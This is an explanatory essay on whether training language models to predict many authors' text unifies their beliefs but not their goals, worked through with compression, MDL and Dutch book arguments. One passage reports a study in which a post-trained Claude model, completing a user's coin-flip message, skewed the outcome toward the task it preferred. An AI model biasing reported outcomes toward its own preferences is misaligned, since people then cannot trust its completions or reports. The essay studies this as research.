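# Why predicting many authors' text may unify beliefs but not goals

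## The claim, and what it means for beliefs or goals to be unified

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it on a vast collection of books, news articles, computer code and forum posts, adjusting its internal numbers (its parameters) so that it gives higher probability to the token that comes next. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the procedure is called next-token prediction. The millions of people who wrote the documents lived in one world, but they disagreed about parts of it and wanted very different things. The question is what a single network ends up storing about that world, and about what those people wanted, when it is trained to predict all of their writing.

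### Prediction measured in bits

There is an exact measure of how well a model predicts. Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, a benchmark built from newly published text, define the code length of a document with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ as

$$B = -\log_2 p(x_1, \dots, x_T) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log_2 p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gave to token number $t$ after reading all the earlier ones. The result is a number of bits. Suppose a document has three tokens and a model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. They cost 1, 2 and 3 bits, or 6 in total. A better model that gives each token a probability of 1/2 needs only 3.

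Arithmetic coding can store the text in about this many bits. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and, at each token, narrows it to a slice whose share of the current interval equals the token's probability. After the three tokens above, the remaining slice is 1/64 wide, and it takes about six binary digits to identify it. Anyone who runs the same model can recover the text exactly from those digits. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers already minimise the expected code length when they train a language model, so training one amounts to training a compressor.

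Current models compress text very well. On documents collected in July 2026, the best model that Tan and colleagues list needed on average 6.0% of the original size, with 9.2% for English fiction and 3.2% for C++ code. The formula leaves out the space needed to store the model. Delétang and colleagues found that a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters shrank a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, but counting the parameters brought the total to about fourteen times the original. The equivalence also reveals little about the inside of a network. According to *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026), the known theory linking prediction to compression holds at an idealised level and gives no guarantees yet for particular large models. Two models could reach the same code length even if one had a single account of the world and the other had thousands of partial ones.

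### Authors with beliefs and desires

To ask what a model stores about its authors, one needs some picture of how authors produce text. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, adapts one from the philosophy of action. An author has beliefs $B$, which can take the form of a probability distribution over states of the world, and desires $D$, which rank possible future states. Text then arises in three steps:

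$$(B, D) \sim p_{\text{agent}}, \qquad I \sim p_{\text{intention}}(\cdot \mid B, D), \qquad U \sim p_{\text{utterance}}(\cdot \mid I)$$

Each author in the population has some pair of beliefs and desires. Given those beliefs, the author forms an intention $I$ to communicate something that serves those desires, and the intention produces an utterance $U$. A training corpus is a large sample of such utterances. Beliefs, desires and intentions are latent variables, which help to explain the text but do not appear in it.

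Someone who writes to a friend, "Use the tunnel, the bridge is closed," may believe that the bridge is closed and want the friend to arrive on time, or may know that the bridge is open and want the friend to be late. A reader could tell which belief and goal produced the message only from the surrounding text. Andreas calls the scheme a simplification, since some text has no communicative purpose and some comes from automated processes.

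The claim about unification is that predicting many authors favours a model with one account of the world, because that account helps to predict almost every author. No single set of goals helps in the same way. A model predicts better if it keeps many sets of goals available and uses the text so far to choose between them.

The three steps above treat beliefs and desires the same way, so they don't explain why one would be unified and not the other. Andreas's distinction between the two may explain it. He says that a belief carries a lot of information about what the agent has observed, while a desire is independent of those observations and shows up in what the agent does. Authors observe the same world, so their beliefs have a common cause. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They argue that a capable language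 model could not represent only the individual author of a text, because what people write depends heavily on their surroundings. They expect a model to represent an author's immediate environment in some detail and remote parts of the world more coarsely, since extra detail there improves prediction less and less.

The contrast between beliefs and goals is a matter of degree. Nearly every author wants to be fed and safe, so desires have common causes too. Authors also hold false beliefs, which a model must predict as well. An imitative falsehood is a false answer that a model gives because that answer is likely in the training text.

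### Three meanings of "unified"

Much of the disagreement over the claim comes from the word "unified", which can refer to three properties that need not occur together.

One kind of unity is shared storage. A model has shared storage for a fact if it stores the information once and uses it to predict many different authors. A natural test is to change the stored information in one place and see whether the predictions for all those authors change.

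Unity can also mean constancy, or giving the same answer in every context. A good predictor of many authors should often lack it. Andreas gave a model a short story in which Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When Pat was a physicist, the model continued with the prediction that both would fall at the same rate. When Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expected the ball to land first, then added that this was wrong and explained why.

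Coherence concerns how answers fit together. Beliefs are coherent if they obey the laws of probability, and preferences are coherent only if they contain no cycles, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea. A model can be constant without being coherent. For example, it might always give rain a 70% chance and no rain a 50% chance, which violates the laws of probability.

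A model can have shared storage without constancy or coherence. Suppose it stores the date of the Battle of Hastings once, as 1066. It can use that date to predict a historian who writes 1066, a pupil who misremembers it as 1067, and a novelist who moves the battle by a century for the plot. The answers vary with the author and contradict one another. The true date still helps the model predict all three, because both wrong dates are easier to predict from the right one.

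*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes a difficulty that looks like a side effect of shared storage. Language models that write as a person with little education struggle to "unknow" what that person would not know. Models trained only on prediction reproduce many typical human errors, but usually less often than people make them. This observation comes from the paper's discussion of open problems, and it has other possible explanations, such as the model guessing wrongly who is writing. Still, a model that stored facts separately for each kind of author should be less likely to err by showing too much knowledge.

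Facts about what people want are also facts about the world, so a model can have shared knowledge about goals without having unified goals of its own. It may store once how ambition works, or what a person short of money tends to do, and use that knowledge for every character to whom it applies. The model's own goals would be unified only if a single ranking of outcomes governed what it writes across contexts, and the claim is that prediction training does not favour this.

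Philosophers draw related distinctions for people. Standard formal models of belief assume what Lai (2025), in *Fragmentation and the preface paradox*, calls the Unified Picture, roughly that one body of belief lies behind everything a person does. Lai argues that we can give up this picture and still keep the core of the requirement that beliefs be consistent. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* presents a decision theory in which a family of credence functions (assignments of degrees of belief) represents a single state of mind. Each function applies under its own conditions of choice, and the theory requires coherence only locally. The parallel with a language model is loose because a model's fragments come from many people's lives rather than one.

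### Simulators and distributions over authors

*Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, is the best-known statement of the view that a language model has no goals of its own. It distinguishes the simulator, the trained network, from the simulacra, the characters and processes that appear in its output. It compares the simulator to the laws of physics, which govern a person with one set of values, a person with the opposite set, and a rock. Using such a network as an agent, janus writes, is like asking an agnostic politician to endorse a hard line. The politician speaks convincingly but could argue the other side just as easily.

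This leads to the prediction orthogonality thesis, which is that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents that pursue any objective, with any degree of skill up to the limit of the model's own power. The argument starts from an older thesis in AI alignment, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. If such agents can exist and a model can in principle predict them, then the model can simulate them. Hubinger and colleagues think the prediction orthogonality thesis is basically right.

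The thesis is not enough to establish the claim, because it concerns what a predictor can do, not which characters training makes likely. The same thesis also holds for beliefs, since a predictor can simulate a flat-earther or an astronomer equally well. If beliefs and goals differ, the difference must lie in the code length a model needs to represent them.

*Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame* argues that even a very capable model's output corresponds to a distribution over all the authors and processes that could have produced the text so far, rather than to one simulation of one agent. The essay's example is a prompt written like a news report that the American senator John McCain had been seen tending bar at a seedy nightclub. A few quick samples suggested that the model assigned about 90% probability to the text coming from The Onion, a satirical newspaper. Even if a model assigned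 all its probability to The Onion, it would presumably still spread that probability across the newspaper's writers and possible publication dates.

Kang and colleagues write this distribution as a formula:

$$p(u \mid c) = \int p(u \mid c, z)\, p(z \mid c)\, dz$$

Here $c$ is the text so far, $u$ is the next utterance and $z$ is the hidden state of the author, including emotions, beliefs and goals. The term $p(z \mid c)$ is the probability of each kind of author given the text, and the prediction averages over all of them, which makes it a context-conditioned mixture. These probabilities shift as the text grows. In an example from Andreas, a model that has just produced half a sentence arguing that rutabagas are sentient must then infer what else a person with that opinion would believe. Beliefs and goals are both part of $z$. The claim adds a body of information outside $z$, which $p(u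 \mid c, z)$ uses whoever the author is.

The same critique of *Simulators* includes a warning that long generated samples are an indirect guide to what training has favoured. A model could give 1% of its probability at every step to a token that never occurs in real documents, and its code length would rise by only about 0.015 bits per token. But a 1,000-token passage generated by that model would almost certainly contain the stray token, and prediction training places no constraint on what the model writes after it.

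### Whether the model as a whole believes anything

Andreas seems to contradict the part of the claim about beliefs. He argues that when a corpus comes from people with incompatible beliefs, there is no reason to expect the language model as a whole to hold a belief about any proposition. In his view, only the individual agents that the model represents in a given context have beliefs. He illustrates this with a small network trained on an invented encyclopedia whose authors contradict one another.

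Distinguishing the meanings of "unified" resolves part of the conflict. Andreas denies that the whole model takes a side, as a person who believes something does. He accepts that such a network holds a great deal of information about how propositions relate to each other and to text, which is compatible with shared storage. A real disagreement remains over truth. In the invented encyclopedia, the authors' beliefs are given and no shared world has shaped them, so a predictor could use only a record of who believes what. Real authors' beliefs depend partly on how things are. The belief half of the claim depends on whether this makes it worthwhile for a model to mark some propositions as true, as well as recording who asserts them.

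### Base models and post-trained models

Everything so far concerns base models, which are trained only on next-token prediction. Assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT are post-trained models, which developers make by training a base model further on dialogues to strengthen the responses they prefer. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an account in which a base model learns many personas, some more probable than others, and post-training selects one, the Assistant, and develops it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) defend a version of this account in *The Persona Selection Model*. They think it makes sense to speak of the beliefs and goals of a character such as the Assistant, but they are more doubtful about speaking that way of the network.

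Post-training changes the properties the claim describes. Kang and colleagues compared base models with post-trained versions of the same models by having each continue real conversations as the human user. On a scale where 1 means model text and human text are statistically indistinguishable, base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on three collections of dialogue, and the post-trained versions scored substantially lower. In a travel-planning task, the user had a private list of wishes. Human users expressed an average of 0.9 wishes per message, compared with 0.9 to 1.2 for base models and 2.8 to 6.6 for post-trained models. The post-trained models sometimes brought up outdoor seating in reply to "how are you".

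Marks and colleagues found a change that bears more directly on goals. They wrote a message in which a human user tells the model that a coin flip will decide its task. Heads means a probability exercise, and tails means a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The message breaks off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a post-trained model, continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, even though it was completing the user's words, not its own. Across 50 variants, it favored whichever outcome led to the task it preferred, while its base model typically stayed close to 50%. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the network itself has acquired preferences or the Assistant's traits have carried over into other text. Either way, the bias appeared with post-training, so it isn't evidence that prediction alone unifies goals.

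Inferring from a model's answers whether its beliefs are unified requires the same caution. If a chat assistant gives one steady answer to a disputed question, its developers may have trained it to do so. A base model that gives different answers in different contexts may still store the fact once and be predicting what different people would say. The story of Pat and the bowling ball is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Andreas generated it with a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions, and that training may have contributed to the helpful correction at the end.

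## The compression argument, worked through in bits

Code length doesn't include how much a model had to store to predict the text, but the argument about beliefs and goals depends on both. A fact is worth storing if it shortens the code for many authors' text by more, in total, than the space it takes up. Minimum description length (MDL), a principle from statistics, measures both code length and storage in bits.

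### Counting the model as well as the text

The information theorist Jorma Rissanen began publishing on MDL in 1978. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives its simplest version. The best hypothesis $H$ for some data $D$ is the one that minimises

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

where $L(H)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis, and $L(D \mid H)$ is the number needed to describe the data with its help. If the hypothesis assigns probabilities, the second term is $-\log_2 P(D \mid H)$, which is the code length from the previous section. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, describe the sum as a message. Alice first sends Bob a model and then sends the data, encoded with that model. She picks the model that makes the whole message shortest.

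Grünwald's standard example is fitting a curve to scattered points. A straight line takes few bits to describe but misses most of the points, so Alice needs many more bits to correct its errors. A very wiggly curve can pass through every point but takes many bits to describe. The shortest message usually comes from a curve in between, which is fairly simple and fits fairly well.

MDL does not assume that any of the candidate models is true. Grünwald presents the preference for simple models as a strategy for learning from limited data, and denies that it assumes the world is simple. This matters when authors share false beliefs.

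### Facts that many authors write about

In an invented corpus, 1,000 authors write about a world with 100 yes/no facts, such as whether a certain bridge is open. A model initially assigns equal probability to yes and no for each fact. Each author writes one document with 20 statements, all on different facts. On average, 90% of the statements are true, and the errors are random. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the reader already knows which fact each statement concerns, so the code only has to supply the yes or no.

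With 20,000 statements, a model that has learned none of the facts can do no better than give each answer a probability of 1/2. Encoding the answers then takes 1 bit per statement, or 20,000 bits in all.

A model with a shared table of facts spends 100 bits on the table and then gives the true answer a probability of 0.9. A true statement now costs $-\log_2 0.9 = 0.152$ bits and a false one costs $-\log_2 0.1 = 3.322$ bits. The average is

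$$0.9 \times 0.152 + 0.1 \times 3.322 = 0.469 \text{ bits}$$

and the total is $100 + 20{,}000 \times 0.469 = 9{,}480$ bits, less than half of the original cost.

The table saves 0.531 bits per statement, so by the tenth author it has saved more bits than it takes to store. Each later author adds to the saving without making the table larger. A single entry takes 1 bit to store, so it is worth including only if its fact comes up at least twice in the corpus.

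The simplest argument for shared storage is that separate tables for each author would take more bits than no table. Each document covers 20 facts, so 1,000 separate tables would take 20,000 bits, and recording the statements would bring the total to 29,380.

### Goals that differ between authors

Each author also chooses between two sides 20 times, for example by praising one of two political parties. Half of the authors favour each side, and each author chooses their favoured side 90% of the time.

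Storing one global goal saves no bits. The choices split evenly across all authors, so a model that makes the same prediction for everyone can do no better than give each side a probability of 1/2, and encoding the 20,000 choices takes 20,000 bits. A model that always favored one goal, giving the first side a probability of 0.9, would need an average of 1.737 bits per choice, or about 34,700 bits in total.

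Suppose the code starts each document with a one-bit label for the author's side. The labels take 1,000 bits. Each choice then takes 0.469 bits, just as each statement did with the table of facts, so the total is $1{,}000 + 9{,}380 = 10{,}380$ bits. The table of facts and the labels each save about half the bits, but only the labels grow with the number of authors. With twice as many authors, the table would still take 100 bits and the labels would take 2,000.

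Real documents don't come with such labels, so a language model has to infer the author's side from the text. This takes almost exactly the same number of bits in total. Before the first choice, both sides are equally likely, so that choice takes 1 bit. The second takes 0.68 bits on average, because the first was a strong clue, and the third takes 0.59. The average keeps falling towards 0.469 bits. Over the whole document, the excess above 0.469 bits per choice adds up to just under 1 bit, about what the label would have needed. The first three choices account for 0.86 bits of that excess.

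*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) shows that this kind of inference follows from the training objective whenever a corpus mixes several sources. In one of the paper's invented corpora, some sequences repeat the name Mr. Dursley and others repeat Mr. Wonka, with filler words in between. A trained network cannot reliably predict which name will follow the first "Mr.", but after one name has appeared, it predicts the same name again with high confidence. In another corpus, each sequence records the tosses of one coin drawn from a bag of coins with different biases. During training, the networks' loss at each position approached the value that the theory predicts for an ideal observer.

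The coin example also applies to traits that come in degrees, as most human preferences do. With very many possible biases, the excess after $\ell$ tosses is about $0.72/\ell$ bits per toss, which halves each time the sequence doubles in length but never reaches zero. In total, placing an author on the scale takes about one more bit for a document four times as long. When Riechers and colleagues gave a fair coin to a network trained on many biased ones, its predictions at first got worse, because the first few tosses made the coin look biased. A moderate author could likewise look like a partisan for a sentence or two, which would add to the excess.

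Facts follow the same arithmetic if the model has to learn them from the corpus. The first statement about a fact takes 1 bit to encode, the second takes less, and the total excess for that fact is at most 1 bit. What the model has learned about the bridge also helps it predict the next author's text, so it is worth keeping in the network's parameters. But the model has to infer the author's side again with each new document, because one author's side gives no information about the next author's.

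### Myths that some authors share

So far the errors have been random, but real errors often aren't. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 authors believe the same 20 myths, which are false answers to 20 of the 100 questions. On those questions, the believers give the false answer 90% of the time, and everyone else gives the true answer 90% of the time. If the statements are spread evenly over the questions, 4,000 of them concern a myth.

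With a single table for everyone, the true answer appears in $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 66\%$ of these statements. Each statement then takes 0.925 bits to encode, and the 4,000 take about 3,700. This figure favors the single table, because it assumes that the model's predictions are already less confident on exactly these 20 topics. If the model still assigned 90% probability to the true answers, the total would rise to about 4,900 bits.

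The alternative is to label each author as a believer or a non-believer. The cost has three parts:

- **Labels:** 881 bits. Because the split is 30 to 70, a label costs 0.881 bits on average, slightly less than a full bit.
- **List of myths:** 69 bits, enough to pick out 20 topics from 100. The list doesn't need to include the false answers, since each is simply the opposite of the fact in the table.
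- **Statements:** 1,876 bits, at 0.469 bits each.

The total is 2,826 bits, which saves 874. The model does best by coding the shared error the way it codes a goal, storing the content of the myths once and a label for each document.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, writes out a general version of this sum for a corpus in which a correct system of rules $T_1$ and a false one $T_2$ both supply answers:

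$$L(T_1) + L(T_2) + L(\{z_i\}) + \sum_i L(a_i \mid T_{z_i})$$

$z_i$ is the label for the system that produced answer $a_i$. The first two terms are the number of bits needed to store the systems, the third is the number for the labels, and the last is the number for the answers. The label term is zero if the question alone determines which system the answer will follow. In the invented corpus, this would happen if believers wrote only about certain topics and non-believers never wrote about them.

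Whether the label is worth having depends on the amount of text. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, study data that comes from several environments, each with its own misleading regularities. They split the total cost of a model $p$ into a fixed part and a part that grows with the number of examples $N$:

$$L(p) + N \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p)\right]$$

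The divergence $D_{KL}$ is the number of extra bits per example that a model needs because its probabilities differ from the true ones, $p^*$. With little data, the fixed part makes up most of the total, so a simple model is best. With enough data, the best model is one that identifies which environment an example comes from and adjusts its prediction, however complicated that model is. In the invented corpus, the list of myths saves more bits than it adds after about 73 authors, even compared with the generous version of the single table.

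In the ideal case, more text makes it worthwhile for a model to learn shared errors in more detail, rather than to ignore them and predict the truth, as one might hope. The table of facts remains useful, but it becomes only one of the things the model uses to predict what a given author will write.

Nothing in the code marks the table as true either. Alice could store the believers' answers as her main table and list the 20 topics on which other authors disagree, and the message would be exactly as long. If 700 authors believed the myths instead of 300, the best single table would contain the myths. As Krestnikov puts it, "models compress text, not reality". Answers shorten the message by being common across authors, and true answers have an advantage only to the extent that living in the same world leads people to agree on them.

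### Correlation across authors

Two more cases help show what produces the difference between facts and goals. In the first, all 1,000 authors favour the same side, so storing the goal takes one bit and encoding the goal and choices together takes $1 + 9{,}380 = 9{,}381$ bits. In the second, each document refers 20 times to a yes/no fact about its author's private life, such as whether the author's garden floods in winter, and is correct 90% of the time. Knowing whether one author's garden floods doesn't help predict whether another's does, so a shared table doesn't help and each document needs its own bit.

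| What the authors express | Items to encode | Bits with one setting for everyone | Bits with a label for each document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 public facts | 20,000 | 9,480 | no further saving |
| A goal on which authors split evenly | 20,000 | 20,000 | 10,380 |
| 20 myths that 300 authors believe | 4,000 | 3,700 | 2,826 |
| A goal that all authors share | 20,000 | 9,381 | no further saving |
| A private fact about each author | 20,000 | 20,000 | 10,380 |

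The private fact takes exactly as many bits to store as the divisive goal, and the universal goal takes as few as a public fact. Where the information should be stored depends on how strongly it is correlated across authors, not on whether it is a belief or a goal.

Prediction therefore unifies beliefs but not goals only to the extent that people agree more about how things are than about what they want. They plainly do when the belief is about the boiling point of water or the location of Paris. But beliefs about religious doctrine or the causes of a recent war may divide people in much the same way as loyalties do, and an ideal code would then encode both similarly.

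For a label to shorten the code, the choices within a document must also be correlated. One bit was enough for 20 choices because all 20 reflected the same preference. If each author instead took sides independently in 20 unrelated disputes, no label could shorten the code, and it would again take 20,000 bits. Real opinions fall between these two cases. An author's view on taxes often helps to predict their view on trade unions, so it is worthwhile for a model to represent types of author as well as separate opinions.

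The labels can be short only because the model has already stored what they refer to. Suppose there are 16 kinds of goal, and describing how a person with each kind behaves takes 1,000 bits. For 1,000 authors with one document each, describing every author's goal from scratch would take 1,000,000 bits. Storing the 16 descriptions once takes 16,000 bits, and a 4-bit label in each document adds 4,000, for a total of 20,000. Knowledge about goals can therefore be as unified as knowledge about bridges, even though the code does not favor any of the 16 goals beyond recording how common each one is.

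### Mistaken authors and lying authors

The example so far assumes that the 300 invented believers are sincere. They could instead know the truth about all 20 topics and want their readers to believe the myths. If they wrote the same statements, the code would stay the same, with 881 bits for the labels, 69 for the list and 1,876 for the statements. The label that meant "believes the myths" could equally mean "wants readers to believe the myths".

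The problem is built into Andreas's account of authorship. A model sees only the utterances $U$, so it learns from a sum over all the beliefs, desires and intentions that could lie behind them:

$$p(U) = \sum_{B, D, I} p(B, D)\, p(I \mid B, D)\, p(U \mid I)$$

Many different populations of authors would give the same $p(U)$. Code length can't separate error from deceit if both predict the same text.

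A predictor can separate liars from believers when the text contains other evidence of what the author believes. For example, a liar who tells everyone that the bridge is closed may drive across it in the next paragraph. Suppose that half of the 300 authors are liars, and that each of the 300 documents also describes five of the author's own actions, which match the author's real beliefs 90% of the time. Without a label for liar or believer, the 1,500 actions take 1 bit each. Adding this second label takes 300 bits but reduces each action to 0.469 bits, for a total of about 1,004 bits, nearly 500 fewer than before. If the documents didn't describe actions, the second label would add 300 bits and save nothing.

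Human writing contains many clues that separate lying from error. Novels report what characters secretly think, and court records include both what people said and what they did. Representing lying and error as different things should help a model predict such text. The model may still be unable to tell which one explains a false claim in a particular forum post, because a short post may contain no evidence either way.

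The same ambiguity applies to the distinction between beliefs and goals. If a model has an internal feature that is active for authors who assert the 20 myths, the feature's role in prediction may not show whether it represents something they believe or something they want. To tell which, a researcher would need texts where the belief and the want would lead authors to write different things.

### From an ideal code to a trained network

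These sums describe the shortest possible code, but developers don't search for it. The usual training objective, next-token prediction, minimises $L(D \mid H)$ and omits the other term, $L(H)$. A network with billions of parameters has room for many copies of a 100-bit table, and its training loss doesn't directly penalise the extra copies.

Delétang and colleagues describe a way to include the model in the total code length without counting its parameters. In this method, called prequential coding, the sender and the receiver train identical networks as the data arrive. The sender encodes each new piece of text with the current network, and then both sides update their copies, so the sender never has to transmit the parameters. The total code length is the loss summed over training, plus the length of the training program.

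Counted this way, the benefit of shared storage is faster learning. A network that learns about the bridge from one author and immediately uses it to predict the next has a lower total than one that must relearn the fact for each type of author. The argument then needs to assume only that training favours networks that learn quickly from one author to the next. This is more plausible than assuming that training finds the most compact network, but it is also weaker, because a network can learn quickly and still end up with duplicates.

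Experiments with small networks show how far ordinary training can be from the ideal. Shaw and colleagues proved that, for Transformers (the type of network behind most language models), there are training objectives, measured in bits, whose minimum approaches the best possible compression as the networks grow. They tested one on deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A network they built by hand needed about 870 bits for its parameters and was right on every test string, including strings longer than those in training. Training from random parameters failed to find this solution, even though it scored better on the objective, and produced a network that needed about 2.8 million bits. That network got every training example right, but only 60% of the longer strings.

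*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training would keep a perfect solution that it already had. The experiments started from small networks that predicted simple artificial languages perfectly. For strings of matched brackets, the perfect network took 113 bits to describe and encoded the training data in about 1,544. A search that rewarded only fit to the data, with a cap on network size, replaced it with a network that took 353 bits to describe and encoded the training data in about 1,506. The fit improved by 38 bits, but the description grew by 240. On new strings, the second network's code was 15% longer than the ideal. When the search counted both the network's description and the encoded data, it stayed with a 113-bit network.

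That search worked by random mutation, but Abudy and colleagues also used gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, on three of the languages. Those networks also drifted away from the perfect solutions. The training sets were tiny compared with those of language models, and a network can gain much more by memorising chance patterns in a small data set than in a large one. The results are a reason to doubt that training finds the shortest code, but they are weaker evidence about whether a large model shares a fact across the thousands of authors who mention it.

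Computing power also limits the benefit of a unified account of the world, because a model can benefit from the account only where it can work out what it implies for the next word. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines the information in data relative to an observer with limited computation. It takes the program that gives the shortest total code within the time limit and divides that total into structure, the length of the program, and randomness, the number of bits needed to encode the data using the program. In the example of the facts, the structure is the 100-bit table and the randomness is the other 9,380 bits. If the answers depended on a calculation too long for the model to carry out, they would look random to it, and the rule behind them would not help it predict them.

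Some evidence suggests that networks broadly follow the ideal code. Marty and colleagues trained networks to say whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The images also contained two other clues, a colour that often went with the right answer and a small watermark that carried information about which environment the image came from. The watermark was very informative, but using it meant memorising many arbitrary patterns. As the training data grew, the networks moved from one clue to another as the theory predicts for an ideal two-part code.

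The results from text are less clear-cut. Krestnikov presents the formula for mixed rule systems as a description of an ideal learner, not as a theorem about gradient descent, and one of its predictions failed in small models trained on contradictory solutions to mathematical problems. If description length determined which answers the models favoured, they should have favoured the correct ones more strongly when the false rule took more bits to store, but they did not.

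## Whether pooled predictions can be coherent: formal arguments

A model that cannot identify a text's author has to spread its probability over several possible authors. We need a rule for turning that spread into answers before we can attribute beliefs or preferences to the model itself. The simplest rule, greedy selection, takes the most likely output each time. When authors disagree, it can produce contradictory answers even if every author is consistent.

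### Three consistent authors

Suppose three authors are equally likely to have written a text. From best to worst, the first ranks three options A, B, C; the second ranks them B, C, A; and the third ranks them C, A, B. When the model has to choose between A and B, it gives A a probability of 2/3, because two of the three authors prefer it. B has the same advantage over C, and C over A. Greedy selection therefore picks A over B, B over C and C over A, which is a cycle. Voting theorists call this Condorcet's paradox.

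Pooled beliefs can be incoherent in the same way. Let p be the claim that the bridge is open and q the claim that the tunnel is open. One author believes both, another believes only p, and the third believes only q. The model gives "yes" a probability of 2/3 for p, 2/3 for q and 1/3 for "p and q". Under greedy selection, it therefore affirms p and q separately but denies "p and q".

Averaging removes the inconsistency in both cases. The probabilities 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 are coherent, since anyone who thought the three authors equally likely to be right would assign them. For the preferences, we can give each author's first choice a utility of 2, the second 1 and the last 0. Each option then averages 1, so they tie in the pooled ranking and the cycle disappears.

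The utilities are an extra assumption, because a ranking doesn't show how strongly anyone prefers one option to another. If the first author's utilities were ten times as large, the averages would be 7 for A, 4 for B and 1 for C, which gives a different but still coherent ranking. Probabilities avoid this problem because they run from 0 to 1 for everyone. Still, averaging gives a coherent result for both probabilities and utilities, so pooling alone does not favour beliefs over goals.

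Greedy answers are more likely to be coherent when authors agree. If a single complete view has more than half of the probability, every greedy answer follows that view. But authors can agree closely on each question without any complete view reaching half. Suppose 90% of authors are right about each of seven unrelated facts, and their errors are independent. The greedy answer to whether each fact is true is yes, but only $0.9^7 \approx 48\%$ of authors believe all seven, so the greedy answer to whether all seven are true is no. Preferences are no more prone to incoherence than beliefs. Every author with a consistent ranking must reject at least one step of a preference cycle, so if only 10% of authors reject each step, the cycle needs at least ten options.

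### Bets that lose whatever happens

Goldstein's *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* builds a general argument from cases like these. In the first example, A and B cannot both be true, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.8 for "A or B". Those probabilities are coherent, but under greedy decoding the model answers no to A, no to B and yes to "A or B". Some philosophers would accept these answers because they think a speaker may assert the best guess on each question. Goldstein therefore turns to stated probabilities and then to bets, where inconsistency costs money.

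Suppose the model's predictions reflect three coherent hypotheses about how likely A and B are, and the model divides its probability among them.

| | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Hypothesis 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Most likely answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

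For A and for B, the most likely answer comes from the first hypothesis. For "A or B", the other two hypotheses both give 30%, and their combined weight is greater than the first's. The model therefore outputs a lower probability for "A or B" than for B alone.

A bookmaker can exploit this with a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees the other side a loss. Each bet pays $100 if its claim is true. At its stated prices, the model buys a bet on A for $30, buys one on B for $40 and sells one on "A or B" for $30, which leaves it $40 down. If A or B turns out true, the model collects $100 on one bet and pays out $100 on another. If neither is true, no one pays anything, so the model loses $40 in every case. A person unsure which hypothesis was right would normally quote the weighted averages, and no Dutch book exists against those.

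The corresponding problem for preferences is a money pump. Goldstein's model gives a probability of 0.4 to the ranking A, B, C and 0.2 each to B, C, A; C, A, B; and C, B, A. The rankings therefore favor A over B, B over C and C over A, each with probability 0.6, and an agent that selects greedily will choose accordingly. If it starts with B, it will pay a small fee each time to swap B for A, A for C and C for B. It then has B again and has paid three fees. If first, second and third place have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, each option again averages 1, so an agent that used the averages would have no reason to pay.

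Chatbots usually sample from their probabilities instead of always taking the top answer, which makes their choices even less consistent. The model might pay to swap B for C on one occasion and pay to swap back on the next.

Goldstein traces both failures to a difference between probability and value. When A and B are incompatible, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities, but its expected value is a weighted average of their values. So picking the most likely description of a choice is a different calculation from picking the choice with the highest expected value.

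### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that the model's token probabilities are semantically coherent, meaning that they follow from the probabilities of the propositions the words express. For example, the probability of "yes" to "Is A true?" should equal the probability of "no" to "Is A not true?". Real models do not fully satisfy this assumption. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) argues that language models give logically equivalent sentences different probabilities, and that this also exposes them to Dutch books. Violating the assumption haphazardly therefore does not protect a model from Dutch books.

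A model might give coherent answers if it departed from the best predictions in a carefully chosen way. Goldstein imagines a model that first settles its answers about A and B, then adjusts its probabilities for "A or B" to match. Having answered "no" twice, it would give "no" a probability of at least 0.51 for the third question, even though 80% of the relevant text says "yes". Its greedy answers would then be consistent, but its predictions would be worse. At a probability of 0.51, each answer about "A or B" would take an average of 1.02 bits to encode instead of 0.72, so training to minimize code length pushes against this kind of coherence.

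Goldstein also assumes that the model is uncertain about likelihoods and preferences. He expects this because human writing on these subjects varies as much as on any other, and because training penalises extreme predictions. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because the basic training objective penalises confidence only where the text doesn't support it. If 99% of authors give the same answer, the best prediction assigns that answer a probability of 99%. The argument therefore applies mainly to topics on which authors disagree. A corpus with millions of authors surely contains some, which is enough to make a greedy predictor exploitable in at least some cases. Goldstein leaves open how common these cases are.

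A model could also do the averaging internally and then give nearly all its probability to "21%". Goldstein doubts that prediction training would produce this, because the people who wrote the text gave varied answers. That doubt is reasonable for base models but less so for post-trained models, because developers can reward them for giving a single considered estimate.

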